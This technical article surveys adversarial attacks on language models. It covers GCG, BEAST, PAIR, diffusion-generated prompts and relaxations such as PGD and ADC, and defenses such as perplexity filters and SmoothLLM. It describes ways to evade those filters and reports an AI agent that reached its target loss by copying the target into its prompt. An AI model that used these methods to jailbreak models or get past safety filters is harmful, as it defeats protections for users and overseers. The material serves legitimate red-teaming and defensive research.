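GCG searches over token sequences, but most attackers can submit only a string. Suppose the search puts the token "cons" right before the token "istent", which together spell "consistent". GPT-4o's tokenizer has a token for the whole word as well as for each fragment, according to *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025). A tokenizer that reads the string will normally produce the single token. A 20-token suffix then becomes 19 tokens long, every later token shifts one position earlier, and the model receives an input whose loss the search never computed.

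Decoding tokens to text and tokenizing the text again can change the tokens even when a model wrote the text. In the watermarking paper, 99.5% of tokens matched on average after this round trip, but a single mismatch is enough to change the sequence. *Look It Up* (2026) cites measurements by Yan and Murawaki on Llama 2 7B, in which typically fewer than 0.3% of tokens changed but 33.6% of 200-token texts contained at least one change. Independent errors at a rate of 0.2% per token would affect about 33% of such texts (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰). The rate depends on the model and the task. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026), 4.1% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's answers to school mathematics problems changed. Optimized suffixes probably change more often than these texts, because models learn from canonical tokenizations, whereas GCG chooses each token only for its effect on the loss.

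The usual remedy is a filter between steps 3 and 4 that decodes each candidate to a string, tokenizes the string again and discards the candidate unless the same tokens come back. A simpler filter compares only the number of tokens. *Look It Up* uses this check for watermarking, where it is sufficient because only the positions have to line up. It isn't sufficient for an attack, because the tokens can change while their number stays the same. For example, Llama 3's tokenizer turns "peng" followed by "uin" into "p" and "enguin". The filter should also decode and retokenize the suffix together with the surrounding text, because the first token of the suffix may merge with the end of the user's request.

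*Look It Up* reports 0.7 milliseconds per check, so filtering 256,000 candidates would take about three minutes. The filter also restricts the search from arbitrary token sequences to canonical tokenizations. By the containment rule, this can raise the lowest loss the attacker can reach but cannot lower it. However, any sequence the search finds will produce the same tokens when typed as text.

However, Zou and colleagues' suffixes often worked on other models whose tokenizers split them in completely different ways, so the exact tokens are not always essential.

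### Searching without gradients

Attackers can use other sources of proposals, some of which need much less access to the target.

| Search | Source of proposals | What the attacker needs from the target |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradient shortlist | Weights and gradients |
| Random search | Random changes | Log-probability of a chosen token |
| Beam search | The target's own predictions | Next-token probabilities |
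| Rewriting | Another language model | Written responses |
| Infilling | A diffusion language model | Written responses, only to test the prompts |

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) uses random search. The attack appends 25 tokens to a request. Each iteration changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position and keeps the change if it raises the log-probability that the response starts with "Sure". A run makes up to 10,000 evaluations, one per iteration, compared with 256,000 for GCG. The attack allows up to ten restarts, but one was usually enough.

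The attacks by Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on all 50 test requests against every leading model they tried, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Besides searching for a suffix, they wrote a prompt template, which had a 100% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo without any suffix. For difficult requests, they started the search from suffixes that had worked on easier ones. The results show that an attack can succeed without gradients, but not that random search alone is as strong as GCG. Log-probabilities were not available for the Claude models, so for those they had to transfer suffixes from another model or write the start of the response themselves.

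Tests that change only the source of the proposals give mixed results. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) repeated Pandya and colleagues' comparison on AI agents. On a Qwen model, random proposals did as well as gradient-guided ones, and sometimes better. In Geisler and colleagues' jailbreaks of Llama 3 8B, however, random proposals were consistently worse. The gradient seems to carry some information about good swaps, but how much it helps depends on the model and the task.

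Beam search builds the suffix one token at a time. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (2024) introduced BEAST, which keeps several partial prompts, extends each with tokens drawn from the target model's own predictions, and retains the ones with the lowest loss. Cardoso and colleagues explain that the forward pass that scores a candidate also predicts the next token, so no computation is wasted. Because the model gave each chosen token a reasonable probability, the result should also look less like gibberish, which helps against filters that reject improbable text. However, the search can't revise earlier tokens.

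The BEAST paper reports that its attack is 25 to 65 times as fast as gradient-based attacks. Most of the speedup comes from taking fewer steps. In the compute figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a BEAST step takes 2.2 × 10¹⁴ operations, two thirds as many as a GCG step. BEAST needs only 20 steps for a 20-token suffix, so 500 steps of GCG take about 37 times as many operations in total.

A language model can also write the prompts. In PAIR, an attack from 2023, an attacking model uses the target's last response to rewrite the prompt. PAIR doesn't need the target's probabilities, and a step costs less than a third as much as a GCG step. But such attacks have no loss to measure progress, so they usually rely on a model as a judge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested TAP, which explores a tree of such rewrites, and found that its judge, GPT-5-mini, often disagreed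 with an exact check of whether the attack had worked. The attacking model also sometimes refused to write an attack.

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) replaces the step-by-step search with prompts generated by a diffusion language model. Such a model can start from fully masked text and fill in tokens at any position over several rounds, unlike a chatbot, which writes from left to right. The attacker fixes the desired response, restores it after every round, and lets the model fill in a prompt that might have preceded it. If a proportion α of these prompts works on the target, the chance that at least one of N works is 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. With α at 5%, 50 prompts give a 92% chance.

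This method succeeded on every request against Llama 3 8B, compared with 70% for GCG and 25% for PAIR. On three versions of the model with extra defensive training, it succeeded on 98%, 100% and 88% of requests, while GCG succeeded on 20%, 8% and 1%. A request counts as broken if any of the sampled prompts works, so repeated attempts contribute to these rates. But they do not fully explain them, because Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of the request, also reached 100% on the ordinary model but only 2% on the most resistant version. The method wrote its prompts without using the target model, so GCG's failure on the defended models is weak evidence that no effective text exists.

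### What later variants improved

Some researchers kept GCG's search but changed its setup. *Mask-GCG* (2025) removes suffix tokens that contribute little and restores them if the loss rises. On average it removed only 4.1% of a 20-token suffix, which is less than one token, so suffixes of the usual length contain few unnecessary tokens.

In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the end of the prompt is the best place for the added tokens. For each of 50 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, they inserted five tokens at each possible place in turn and ran 100 steps of GCG. The end never gave the lowest loss. This is weaker evidence against the end than it sounds, because a request of 15 tokens has 16 possible places, and if all were equally good, the end would give the lowest loss only about 3 times in 50.

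One attack spreads its tokens over several places, favouring those that receive the most attention from the positions just before the response. Choosing the places takes about 200 milliseconds, and the method raised success rates by 14% on average across several versions of GCG.

*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) compares placing attack tokens at the beginning and at the end of the prompt, using 100 requests. Placing them at the beginning worked better on Qwen2.5-7B (60% success, versus 45% at the end) but worse on Mistral 7B (71% versus 94%). An evaluation that tries only one placement can make a model look safer than it is.

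They also tested how well the attacks transferred among five open models, counting a success if the tokens worked at either end of the prompt. Attacks made on each of the other four models succeeded in 52% to 73% of cases on Vicuna, but in at most 5% on Qwen2.5 and 1% on Llama 2. Direct attacks on Llama 2 succeeded in about 40% of cases, so failed transfer is poor evidence that a model can resist an attacker who has its weights.

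More optimization doesn't necessarily improve transfer. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that the suffix's success on other models rose during the first half of a run and then fell, although the loss on the source models kept decreasing. The suffix had apparently begun to overfit to the source models.

In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) divide the same 500 steps into ten runs of 30 steps, followed by 50 more steps for each of the four most promising suffixes. They choose those four by average loss, the number of requests a suffix already works on, and how high the loss remains on the hardest requests. When suffixes were optimized on Llama 2 7B Chat, the success rate on that model rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. The average across seven other models rose from 52.5% to 69.7%, and the rate on one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rose from 44.8% to 56.7%.

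The choice of the final suffix seems to matter more for transfer than the breadth the title emphasizes. When Xiao and colleagues kept the many short runs but chose the final suffix by average loss alone, success on the other models was only 57.0%, so most of the improvement came from no longer relying on average loss to identify the best suffix.

### When the loss is low and the attack still fails

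An attack can fail because the search doesn't find a prompt that produces the target opening, or because the model produces the opening and then gives a harmless answer. Better optimization helps only with the first problem. Geisler and colleagues give an example of the second, in which GCG made the target opening more than 60% likely on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the rest of the response was harmless.

Tests that demand an exact output avoid the second problem, because the attacker's goal is to produce the target itself. Zou and colleagues' test with exact strings works this way, as do the random target tokens that *Claudini* (2026) uses to compare attacks. For ordinary jailbreaks, *TASO* (2025) measures a conditional success rate: among responses that open agreeably, the share that are successful attacks. If 80% of responses start with "Sure" but only half of those comply, the search has done well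 and the objective is the weak point. If only 10% start with "Sure" but 90% of those comply, the search is the weak point.

The token-forcing loss can also rank suffixes wrongly, because it adds up the losses of all the target tokens. For example, with a ten-token target, one suffix might give the first token a probability of 0.05 and each of the others 0.99, for a total loss of 3.1. Another might give every token a probability of 0.7, for a total loss of 3.6. The first suffix has the lower loss, but the response to it starts with the wrong token 95% of the time and may be a refusal. *Don't Say No* (2024) suggests that this effect may explain why, among suffixes sampled throughout a GCG run, the one with the lowest loss did not have the highest success rate. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) likewise shows a run on Llama 2 in which many suffixes that GCG did not select would have worked, despite their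 higher losses.

Geisler and colleagues replace the fixed opening with a judgement of whole responses. Their attack collects several responses y₁ to y_K to the current prompt x, some of them newly sampled, and a judge model gives each a harmfulness score R between 0 and 1. The search then follows the gradient

Σᵢ (Rᵢ − bᵢ) ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

where bᵢ is the average score of the other responses. If three responses score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are +0.75, −0.3 and −0.45. The attack makes the first response more likely and the other two less likely, whatever words they begin with. This matters because the models sometimes refused in their first sentences and then answered anyway.

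With this objective, GCG's success rate rose from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. Each step takes about four times as much compute as a step of ordinary GCG. On Llama 3 8B, the new objective still did better for most time budgets, even when ordinary GCG could take 5,000 steps.

In a further experiment, Geisler and colleagues kept the old gradient for proposing swaps in the GCG step and used the new objective only to choose among them. This was enough for a high success rate. Even random proposals beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin when the new objective was used to select the swap. Checking candidates exactly makes up for a poor gradient, but only if the check measures what the attacker wants.

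*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) optimizes the prompt toward a target text, but changes that text as the attack proceeds. A fixed target such as "Sure, here is" may be very unlikely for a well-trained model, and may have little to do with the request. Every ten iterations or so, the method samples responses to the current prompt, picks one that is harmful and relevant, and makes it the new target. If progress stalls, it lengthens the suffix. By default it optimizes in continuous space, but it can also use GCG's search. It succeeded on all test requests across 40 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, after an average of 13.68 rounds. On four of those models, the strongest earlier attacks averaged a 53.2% success rate. This comparison probably favours the method somewhat, because the scorer that judged success uses much the same criteria as the one that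 picks the targets.

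## Can an attack be optimized in continuous space and turned back into text?

GCG tests hundreds of swaps at every step because a gradient is a poor guide to the effect of any one swap. A continuous relaxation avoids this problem by letting the attacker adjust all positions at once in small steps, for which the gradient is accurate, and then round the result to tokens. In early attempts, the attack usually stopped working after rounding. Later methods do better, mainly because they bring the search close to real tokens before rounding.

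### Why the nearest token can be a bad choice

Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, x and y, and the loss is 0.1x² + 10y². The loss is lowest at (0, 0), but no token has that embedding. The attacker has to choose between two tokens.

| Token's embedding | Distance from the solution | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.6) | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.4 |

Rounding to the nearest token picks the first, although its loss is nine times as high, because distance weights all directions equally while this loss rises much faster along y than along x. More generally, the gradient is zero at a minimum, so a rounding error δ raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ, the same kind of second-derivative term that HotFlip's estimate leaves out. A 20-token prompt has a further problem, because rounding changes all 20 positions at once and chooses each token independently.

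When attackers search over mixtures of tokens, they usually round each mixture to the token with the largest weight, which is also the nearest one-hot vector. For a mixture of 90% one token and 10% another, the squared distance to that vector is only 0.02. For an even mixture of 1,000 tokens, it is 0.999, so rounding changes the input substantially.

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* tests how much error an attack can tolerate. The attack places one optimized vector before a mathematics problem to make a reasoning model keep producing words such as "Wait" and never finish. An 8-billion-parameter model reached the 4,000-token limit on all 50 test problems, compared with 2% without the attack. Rounding the vector to a real token typically returned the loss to its level before optimization.

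The researchers then trained two such vectors from different random seeds and measured the loss at points along the line between them. The loss stayed low near both ends, so the attack tolerated small errors in the vectors. When they rounded each point to the nearest token, the loss was high along the whole line, including at the ends, so the rounding error was larger than the attack could tolerate.

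They also tried to make the attack more tolerant of rounding by adding noise to the vector during training. Training succeeded even when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 per coordinate, ten times that of the model's token embeddings, but the attack still failed after rounding. One possible reason is that the optimizer made the vector much longer, which would reduce the relative effect of the noise while taking the vector further from any token. Rounding every 300 steps and then resuming training didn't help either. The loss jumped each time, and the jumps did not shrink.

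Rounding is hard here because the attack occupies a single position, so there are only as many possible text attacks as tokens in the vocabulary. It may be that none of them works, in which case no rounding method could have succeeded. The researchers finally wrote the vector into the model's embedding table as the embedding of a chosen token, which requires control of the model's weights.

### Searching over probabilities

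*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) starts from an objective that has no rounding problem. Its method, GBDA, gives every token a score at each position and turns the scores into probabilities. It aims to minimize the average loss over prompts drawn from those probabilities. That average can't be lower than the loss of the best single prompt.

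However, gradients can't pass through a random choice among separate tokens. GBDA therefore replaces each choice with a mixture. If token j has the score θⱼ, GBDA adds random noise gⱼ, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and gives the token the weight

wⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp((θₖ + gₖ)/T)

This is called Gumbel-softmax sampling, and T is its temperature. If two tokens have noisy scores of 1 and 0, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at 0.1. A low temperature keeps each mixture close to a single token, while the noise changes which token that is from one sample to the next.

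After optimizing the scores, GBDA samples real prompts until one fools the model. Some samples fail because the loss on mixtures only approximates the loss on tokens. Even with a penalty for changing the meaning or making the text less fluent, the attack lowered the accuracy of BERT, a common text classifier, from about 95% to 2.5% on news articles.

Both high and low temperatures can cause problems. At a high temperature, the mixtures are spread over many tokens, so rounding changes them a lot. At a low temperature, the gradient for a token's score is proportional to the token's weight, so a token with a weight of 0.00005 has almost no chance to recover, even if it would be a much better choice. A low temperature also concentrates each sample on a few tokens, but the underlying probabilities can stay spread out, as Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) note in *Attacking Large Language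 Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, so two draws may give very different prompts.

### Taking the gradient at real tokens

Another option is to round after every step, so that the search never leaves the real tokens. But rounding can undo small steps. If the tokens are at 0 and 1 and each step moves the embedding from 0 to 0.3, rounding returns it to 0 every time. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a method called PEZ, which keeps the unrounded embedding between steps. At each step, PEZ rounds a copy to the nearest tokens, computes the gradient at the copy, and uses it to update the unrounded embedding. In the example, the unrounded embedding moves to 0.3 and then to 0.6, and the copy switches to the token at 1.

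PEZ computes every loss on a real prompt, so the final rounding doesn't unexpectedly raise the loss. But PEZ never compares candidate tokens, so it can switch to a worse one. With the earlier loss −x + 2x² and tokens at 0 and 1, the slope at 0 is −1, which pushes the embedding up until its rounded copy switches to 1. The loss there is higher and the slope is 3, which pushes the embedding back down. PEZ can go back and forth like this indefinitely, and the original algorithm returns whichever prompt comes last. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) instead runs PEZ for 3,000 steps and keeps the best prompt. It also notes that the unrounded embeddings can drift away from the real tokens.

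PEZ worked well for finding prompts that make an image generator reproduce a given picture. On one set of pictures, its eight-token prompts scored 0.697 for similarity, compared with 0.707 for a tool that used about 77 tokens and a large bank of phrases. A soft prompt of eight vectors, which did not have to match real tokens, scored 0.408. Wen and colleagues had optimized the prompts on a separate model that matches images with text, and the real tokens transferred to the image generator better than the soft prompt did.

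Neither GBDA nor PEZ was much use for attacking chatbots. Zou and colleagues found that both failed on the exact-string test, in which GCG succeeded on most strings. The goal probably matters, because many different changes can make a classifier choose a wrong label, and many captions describe the same picture, but far fewer prompts produce one exact string.

### Mixtures with a limit on their spread

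In 2024, Geisler and colleagues showed that a relaxation could compete with GCG. Their method applies projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers, to the mixture weights. Each iteration has four parts.

1. The method computes the gradient of the loss for all the weights and takes a step downhill.
2. It returns each position's weights to the nearest valid mixture by subtracting the same amount from every weight and setting negative ones to zero. For example, if a step leads to (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), subtracting 0.2 gives (0.7, 0.3, 0), which adds up to 1.
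3. It limits how spread out the mixture is, measured by the Gini index, 1 − Σwⱼ². The index is 0 for a single token and close to 1 for an even mixture of many. The mixture (0.7, 0.3, 0) has an index of 0.42. If the limit is 0.32, the method moves the weights to (0.8, 0.2, 0).
4. It rounds each position to the token with the largest weight, computes the true loss of the resulting prompt, and keeps that prompt if it is the best so far.

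The method therefore returns the best real prompt it found, whatever the final mixtures are. Geisler and colleagues (2025) also decode the rounded tokens to a string and tokenize it again, so that the prompt can be sent as text.

On Vicuna, PGD succeeded in 87% of cases within 60 seconds per prompt, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. PGD ran 28.2 iterations per second, compared with 0.3 for GCG, partly because it attacked 25 prompts in parallel. The test for success was lenient, since it only required that the response contain none of a list of typical refusal phrases.

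The limit on spread contributed little. Adding it to a version that could also vary the prompt's length lowered the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the gain over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. Step 2 already sets many weights to zero, and in one example on Falcon, another open model, the two projections together cut the possible tokens per position from about 65,000 to 10. Choosing among those ten is still difficult, and the search sometimes ran for many iterations without finding a better rounded prompt.

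### Tightening the limit as the loss falls

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, link the limit to the progress of the attack. Their method, ADC, also optimizes mixtures. At each step it counts how many target tokens the model would currently get wrong, and allows each position about

S = exp(number of wrong target tokens)

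tokens with non-zero weight. With ten wrong tokens, S is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit. With three it is 20, and with none it is 1, so every mixture has become a single token. When S is not a whole number, ADC varies the limit across positions. With one wrong token, S is 2.7, so in a 20-token suffix 14 positions may mix three tokens and the other six may mix two.

To apply the limit, ADC keeps the S largest weights at each position, sets the rest to zero and rescales. Hu and colleagues avoid softmax weights because of the vanishing gradients described above. In ADC, a weight of zero can grow again at the next step. ADC also rounds the mixtures at every step and stops if the resulting prompt works.

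On 520 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, ADC succeeded on 96.2% and GCG on 53.8%, although ADC's maximum computation was slightly smaller. ADC ran 16 searches in parallel from different random starting points, and an attack counted as successful if any of them succeeded.

ADC was less reliable when it had to produce an exact string. With Llama 2 7B Chat, it succeeded on 32.6% of strings, compared with 41.3% for GCG. Hu and colleagues observed that ADC makes slow progress once the loss is low, because its steps are large and don't shrink. They therefore added a hybrid that runs GCG for 100 final steps from ADC's best result. It succeeded on 75.4% of the strings with two thirds of GCG's computation. The relaxation seems to be good at finding a promising region, while exact checks of single swaps work better for the final steps.

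### Other ways of approaching real tokens

In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024) optimize free embeddings instead of mixtures. They add a penalty λ‖e − ē‖², which pulls each embedding e towards ē, the average of all token embeddings. Most tokens lie near that average, so the penalty keeps the search in a region that contains many tokens. But it doesn't pull the embedding towards any particular token, and even a token close to the optimized embedding can have a high loss, as the two-dimensional example shows.

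In the paper's own tests on Llama 2, the method succeeded in 31.5% of cases under the stricter of two scoring thresholds, compared with 10% for GCG, 7% for PGD and 5% for embeddings optimized without the penalty. But under the equal computing budget described below, it did far worse than GCG and PGD.

Soft-GCG reuses GBDA's sampling and lowers the temperature during the run, for example from 2 to 0.1. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, report that on Llama 2 7B Chat, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes and had a higher success rate than GCG, which took 81 minutes. On the Gemma 3 models, its success rate fell as model size increased, from 57.7% at 1 billion parameters to 33.6% at 4 billion and 0% at 12 billion.

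These success rates are less well established than the speed, because they come from checking responses for refusal phrases. In another experiment by Cakar and colleagues, which used harmful requests with no attack, this check counted 39% of Llama 2's responses as successes, while a trained classifier counted none.

*Reward Under Attack* searches over mixtures of tokens to raise the grades of flawed mathematical reasoning. The search relies on a gradually increasing penalty on mixtures that are spread across many tokens. On a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, a single free vector was enough to raise the grade substantially. The attack needed 100 real tokens to raise the average grade from 0.237 to 0.954.

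The attack worked less well on larger models. On a 7-billion-parameter version, it raised the grade from 0.287 to 0.352 at best. On a Qwen model, the optimized tokens lowered the grade from 0.658 to 0.437. The paper interprets this as resistance, because this model sets the overall grade to that of the worst step. But the attack did worse than adding no tokens, so the search or the rounding may also have caused the failure.

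### What AI agents made of these methods

*Claudini* compares relaxations with token searches under a fixed computing budget, and reports what happened when AI agents tried to improve on both. In its random-target experiment, the attack must make a model output ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The attack chooses all 15 tokens of the prompt and may use up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Because the targets are meaningless, the result depends on the optimizer rather than on tricks that suit a particular request.

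An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 received the code and results of 33 earlier methods. In each of 100 rounds, it wrote a new variant, ran it on five training targets and studied the results. It started on Qwen2.5-7B and later moved to Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. For comparison, the researchers used a standard search program to tune the settings of 25 of the earlier methods, with 100 trials for each.

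On Qwen, the agent's best method reached a training loss of 0.12. The strongest earlier method, a GCG variant with the altered gradient of Li, Guo and colleagues, reached 1.70 after tuning, and the best single trial of a related variant reached 1.41. On targets the agent had never seen, its method had a loss of 0.26, compared with 2.45 for the tuned GCG variant. If these losses are averages per target token, as they appear to be, the last two correspond to typical probabilities of about 77% and 9% for each token.

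The winning method is ADC with two main changes. ADC averages the loss over its parallel searches, which shrinks each search's gradient as the number of searches grows. The new version sums the losses instead. It also uses a milder form of the altered gradient from Li, Guo and colleagues. A separate agent, based on Kimi K2.6, also arrived at ADC with this gradient and reached a held-out loss of 0.24.

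Other relaxations that the Claude agent tried on Qwen did badly. PGD with the altered gradient ended at a loss of 8.7. Three changes to ADC ended between 10.7 and 12.1: using only the sign of each gradient entry, computing the loss at rounded tokens much as PEZ does, and setting the limit on spread separately for each position. Giving equal probability to all of Qwen's about 152,000 tokens would produce a loss of 11.9, so some of these variants made essentially no progress. But the agent tried each of them only once, while it tested 46 further settings of the winning design, so a lack of tuning may partly explain their failure.

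The paper's appendix gives held-out losses for each method on five models. Methods are untuned unless marked.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Mean of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude agent's best | 4.49 | 1.41 | 1.85 |
| GCG, tuned | 3.05 | 1.68 | 3.26 |
| GCG | 4.15 | 1.78 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 3.54 | 1.88 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 6.63 | 0.27 | 4.47 |
| GBDA | 12.15 | 7.08 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | 10.86 | 3.66 | 11.21 |
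| Regularized relaxation | 13.53 | 16.03 | 16.48 |

PGD and ADC match GCG on average, while GBDA and PEZ still trail it by as much as they did in 2023. ADC's results vary widely between models. Tuning it on Qwen lowered its loss on that model from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised its loss on Llama 2 from 6.63 to 10.89. The agent's method also did worse than tuned GCG on Llama 2. The ranking may not hold for jailbreaks, because the researchers removed components designed for them, such as the extra weight that PGD puts on the first target token.

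A good prompt can exist even when the optimizers in this experiment end with a high loss. Because the whole target fit in the 15-token input, an agent based on GPT-5.5 copied it into the starting prompt and reached a held-out loss of 0.04, lower than any of the optimizers in the comparison of agents. The researchers excluded this approach because it wasn't a better search method. The experiment also allowed any token sequence, so some of the prompts found may turn into different tokens when typed as text.

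### When a relaxed attack survives rounding

The loss after rounding is the loss of the mixtures plus whatever rounding adds. Allowing fewer tokens per position reduces the loss that rounding adds but makes the loss of the mixtures harder to lower. Hu and colleagues measured this trade-off by replacing ADC's changing limit on tokens per position with a fixed one.

| Tokens allowed per position | Success on Vicuna | Success on Llama 2 |
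|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Changes with the loss | 99.8% | 96.2% |

When the search is limited to one token per position, rounding introduces no error, but the search has little freedom. A limit of three gives it more freedom, but on Llama 2 no rounded prompt worked. The same limit did no harm on Vicuna, probably because so many prompts work on that model that rounding still produces one of them even when the error is sizeable.

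The mixtures therefore have to be concentrated enough before rounding that the remaining error doesn't make the attack fail, and how concentrated that is depends on the model and the goal. They also have to become concentrated gradually. The attack on reasoning models rounded its vector abruptly every 300 steps and had to start almost from scratch each time, whereas ADC tightens its limit only as the model predicts more of the target correctly.

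Even then, the gradient at a nearly discrete point is a poor guide to the next move, as it is for GCG. ADC compensates with momentum, which combines each gradient with those of many earlier steps. Removing momentum cut its success rate on Llama 2 from 96.2% to 4.0%. PGD and ADC also test a rounded prompt at every step, so an attack succeeds if any one of these prompts works.

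## Which defenses rely on text being discrete, and do they hold?

Attacks that search over tokens tend to produce strings that no person would write, and these strings often stop working when a few characters are changed. Several defenses exploit these weaknesses. They block some inputs that would have worked, but others may still work and only be harder to find. A defense that relies on this difficulty weakens as attackers' searches improve.

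### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model considers a text. For the tokens x₁ to x_t, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If a model gives each of the four words in "The penguin swims fast" a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. Replacing "fast" with "invoice", which has a probability of 1 in 100,000, raises the perplexity to 100. Typos also raise perplexity. GPT-2's perplexity is 137 on "This film is good" and 1,045 on "This film is goodd", according to *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024). GCG picks every token for its effect on the target text, so its suffixes consist mostly of improbable tokens.

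*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 GCG prompts, and nearly 90% scored above 1,000. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks, especially if they were short or contained code, mathematics or languages other than English. A classifier that used both perplexity and prompt length caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts in the test set. It missed all 23 jailbreaks that people had written, because they read like normal text.

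A long prompt can hide a high-perplexity suffix from a filter that scores the whole prompt at once. If 500 tokens with a perplexity of 20 are followed by a 25-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 27. *LatentBreak* (2025) describes this effect for an attack with a template and suffix of about those lengths. Many filters therefore compute perplexity over short windows and use the highest value.

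Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions of the filter, using windows of ten tokens. Each stopped at least 99% of GCG's suffixes, but the windowed filter also rejected 9% of normal prompts. They then added perplexity to the loss that GCG minimizes. With a small weight on perplexity, almost all suffixes passed the plain filter but only 20% passed the windowed one. With a larger weight, the attack stopped working. They left open whether the filter was strong or the optimizer was weak.

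Later results suggest that the optimizer was weak. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), a filter perfectly separated ordinary optimized suffixes from natural prompts, but suffixes optimized against the filter had lower perplexity than natural prompts. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) uses a simpler filter, which estimates each token's probability from the previous token alone, by counting token pairs in a large body of text. It lets through 99.9% of natural text. Token searches adapted to this filter still worked and outperformed attacks that use a language model to write the prompt.

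A perplexity filter can reject nearly all possible token sequences and still let through a vast number of attacks. Any 20-token sequence with a perplexity of at most 1,000 has a probability of at least 1,000⁻²⁰. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 10⁶⁰ of the 10⁹⁰ possible sequences can pass a filter with that threshold.

Fluent attacks can pass perplexity filters without being adapted to them. In Google's tests, reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter worked extremely well against unreadable injections and poorly against readable ones. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) compares a filter on the prompt's perplexity with one that checks the response for harmful content. Natural-looking suffixes passed the perplexity filter, but the response filter reduced the success of all the tested attacks by roughly 50 to 60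 percentage points, whatever their style.

### Random edits and voting

Changing one letter can change how the tokenizer splits a whole word, which replaces several embeddings at once. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that changing a small share of a GCG suffix's characters often cut its success rate to less than a tenth. Their defense makes N copies of each prompt, randomly changes q% of the characters in each copy, and generates a response to each. A judge labels each response as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns a response whose label matches the majority.

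If each copy defeats the attack with probability α, the probability that the system returns a harmless response is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

Suppose a defense randomly changes ten copies of a prompt, runs the model on each, and blocks the attack if at least half of the copies defeat it. If each copy independently has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, the defense works 99.4% of the time. If that chance is 40%, the defense works only 37% of the time. Voting therefore helps only if the random changes usually defeat the attack.

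With more than six copies of the prompt and random character replacements, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. The success rate of PAIR, which rewrites the whole request in ordinary language, only halved on Vicuna and GPT-4. The defense also requires the model to generate a response for each copy, and it makes normal prompts harder to read. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes reducing this loss by changing the prompt in ways that preserve its meaning.

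Robey and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the attack suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it fails whenever k or more of its characters change. They calculate α from the chance that enough of the random changes land in the suffix. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this assumption in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* and found that the attack's success rate declines gradually as more characters change. On Llama 2, their fitted curve levels off at 1.3% instead of reaching zero.

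They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k changes, which gives

α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k changes land in the suffix)

In their example, the defense changes 24 characters of a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character suffix. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, α is at least 0.93, and a vote among ten copies returns a harmless response more than 99.9% of the time.

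That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε by averaging over many suffixes, while the formula needs a value that holds for the particular suffix used in the attack. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives 5% of the random changes, or that one suffix in twenty survives nearly all of them. In the second case, the attack's overall success rate stays near 5% however many copies vote. An attacker who knows about the defense would look for the suffixes that survive.

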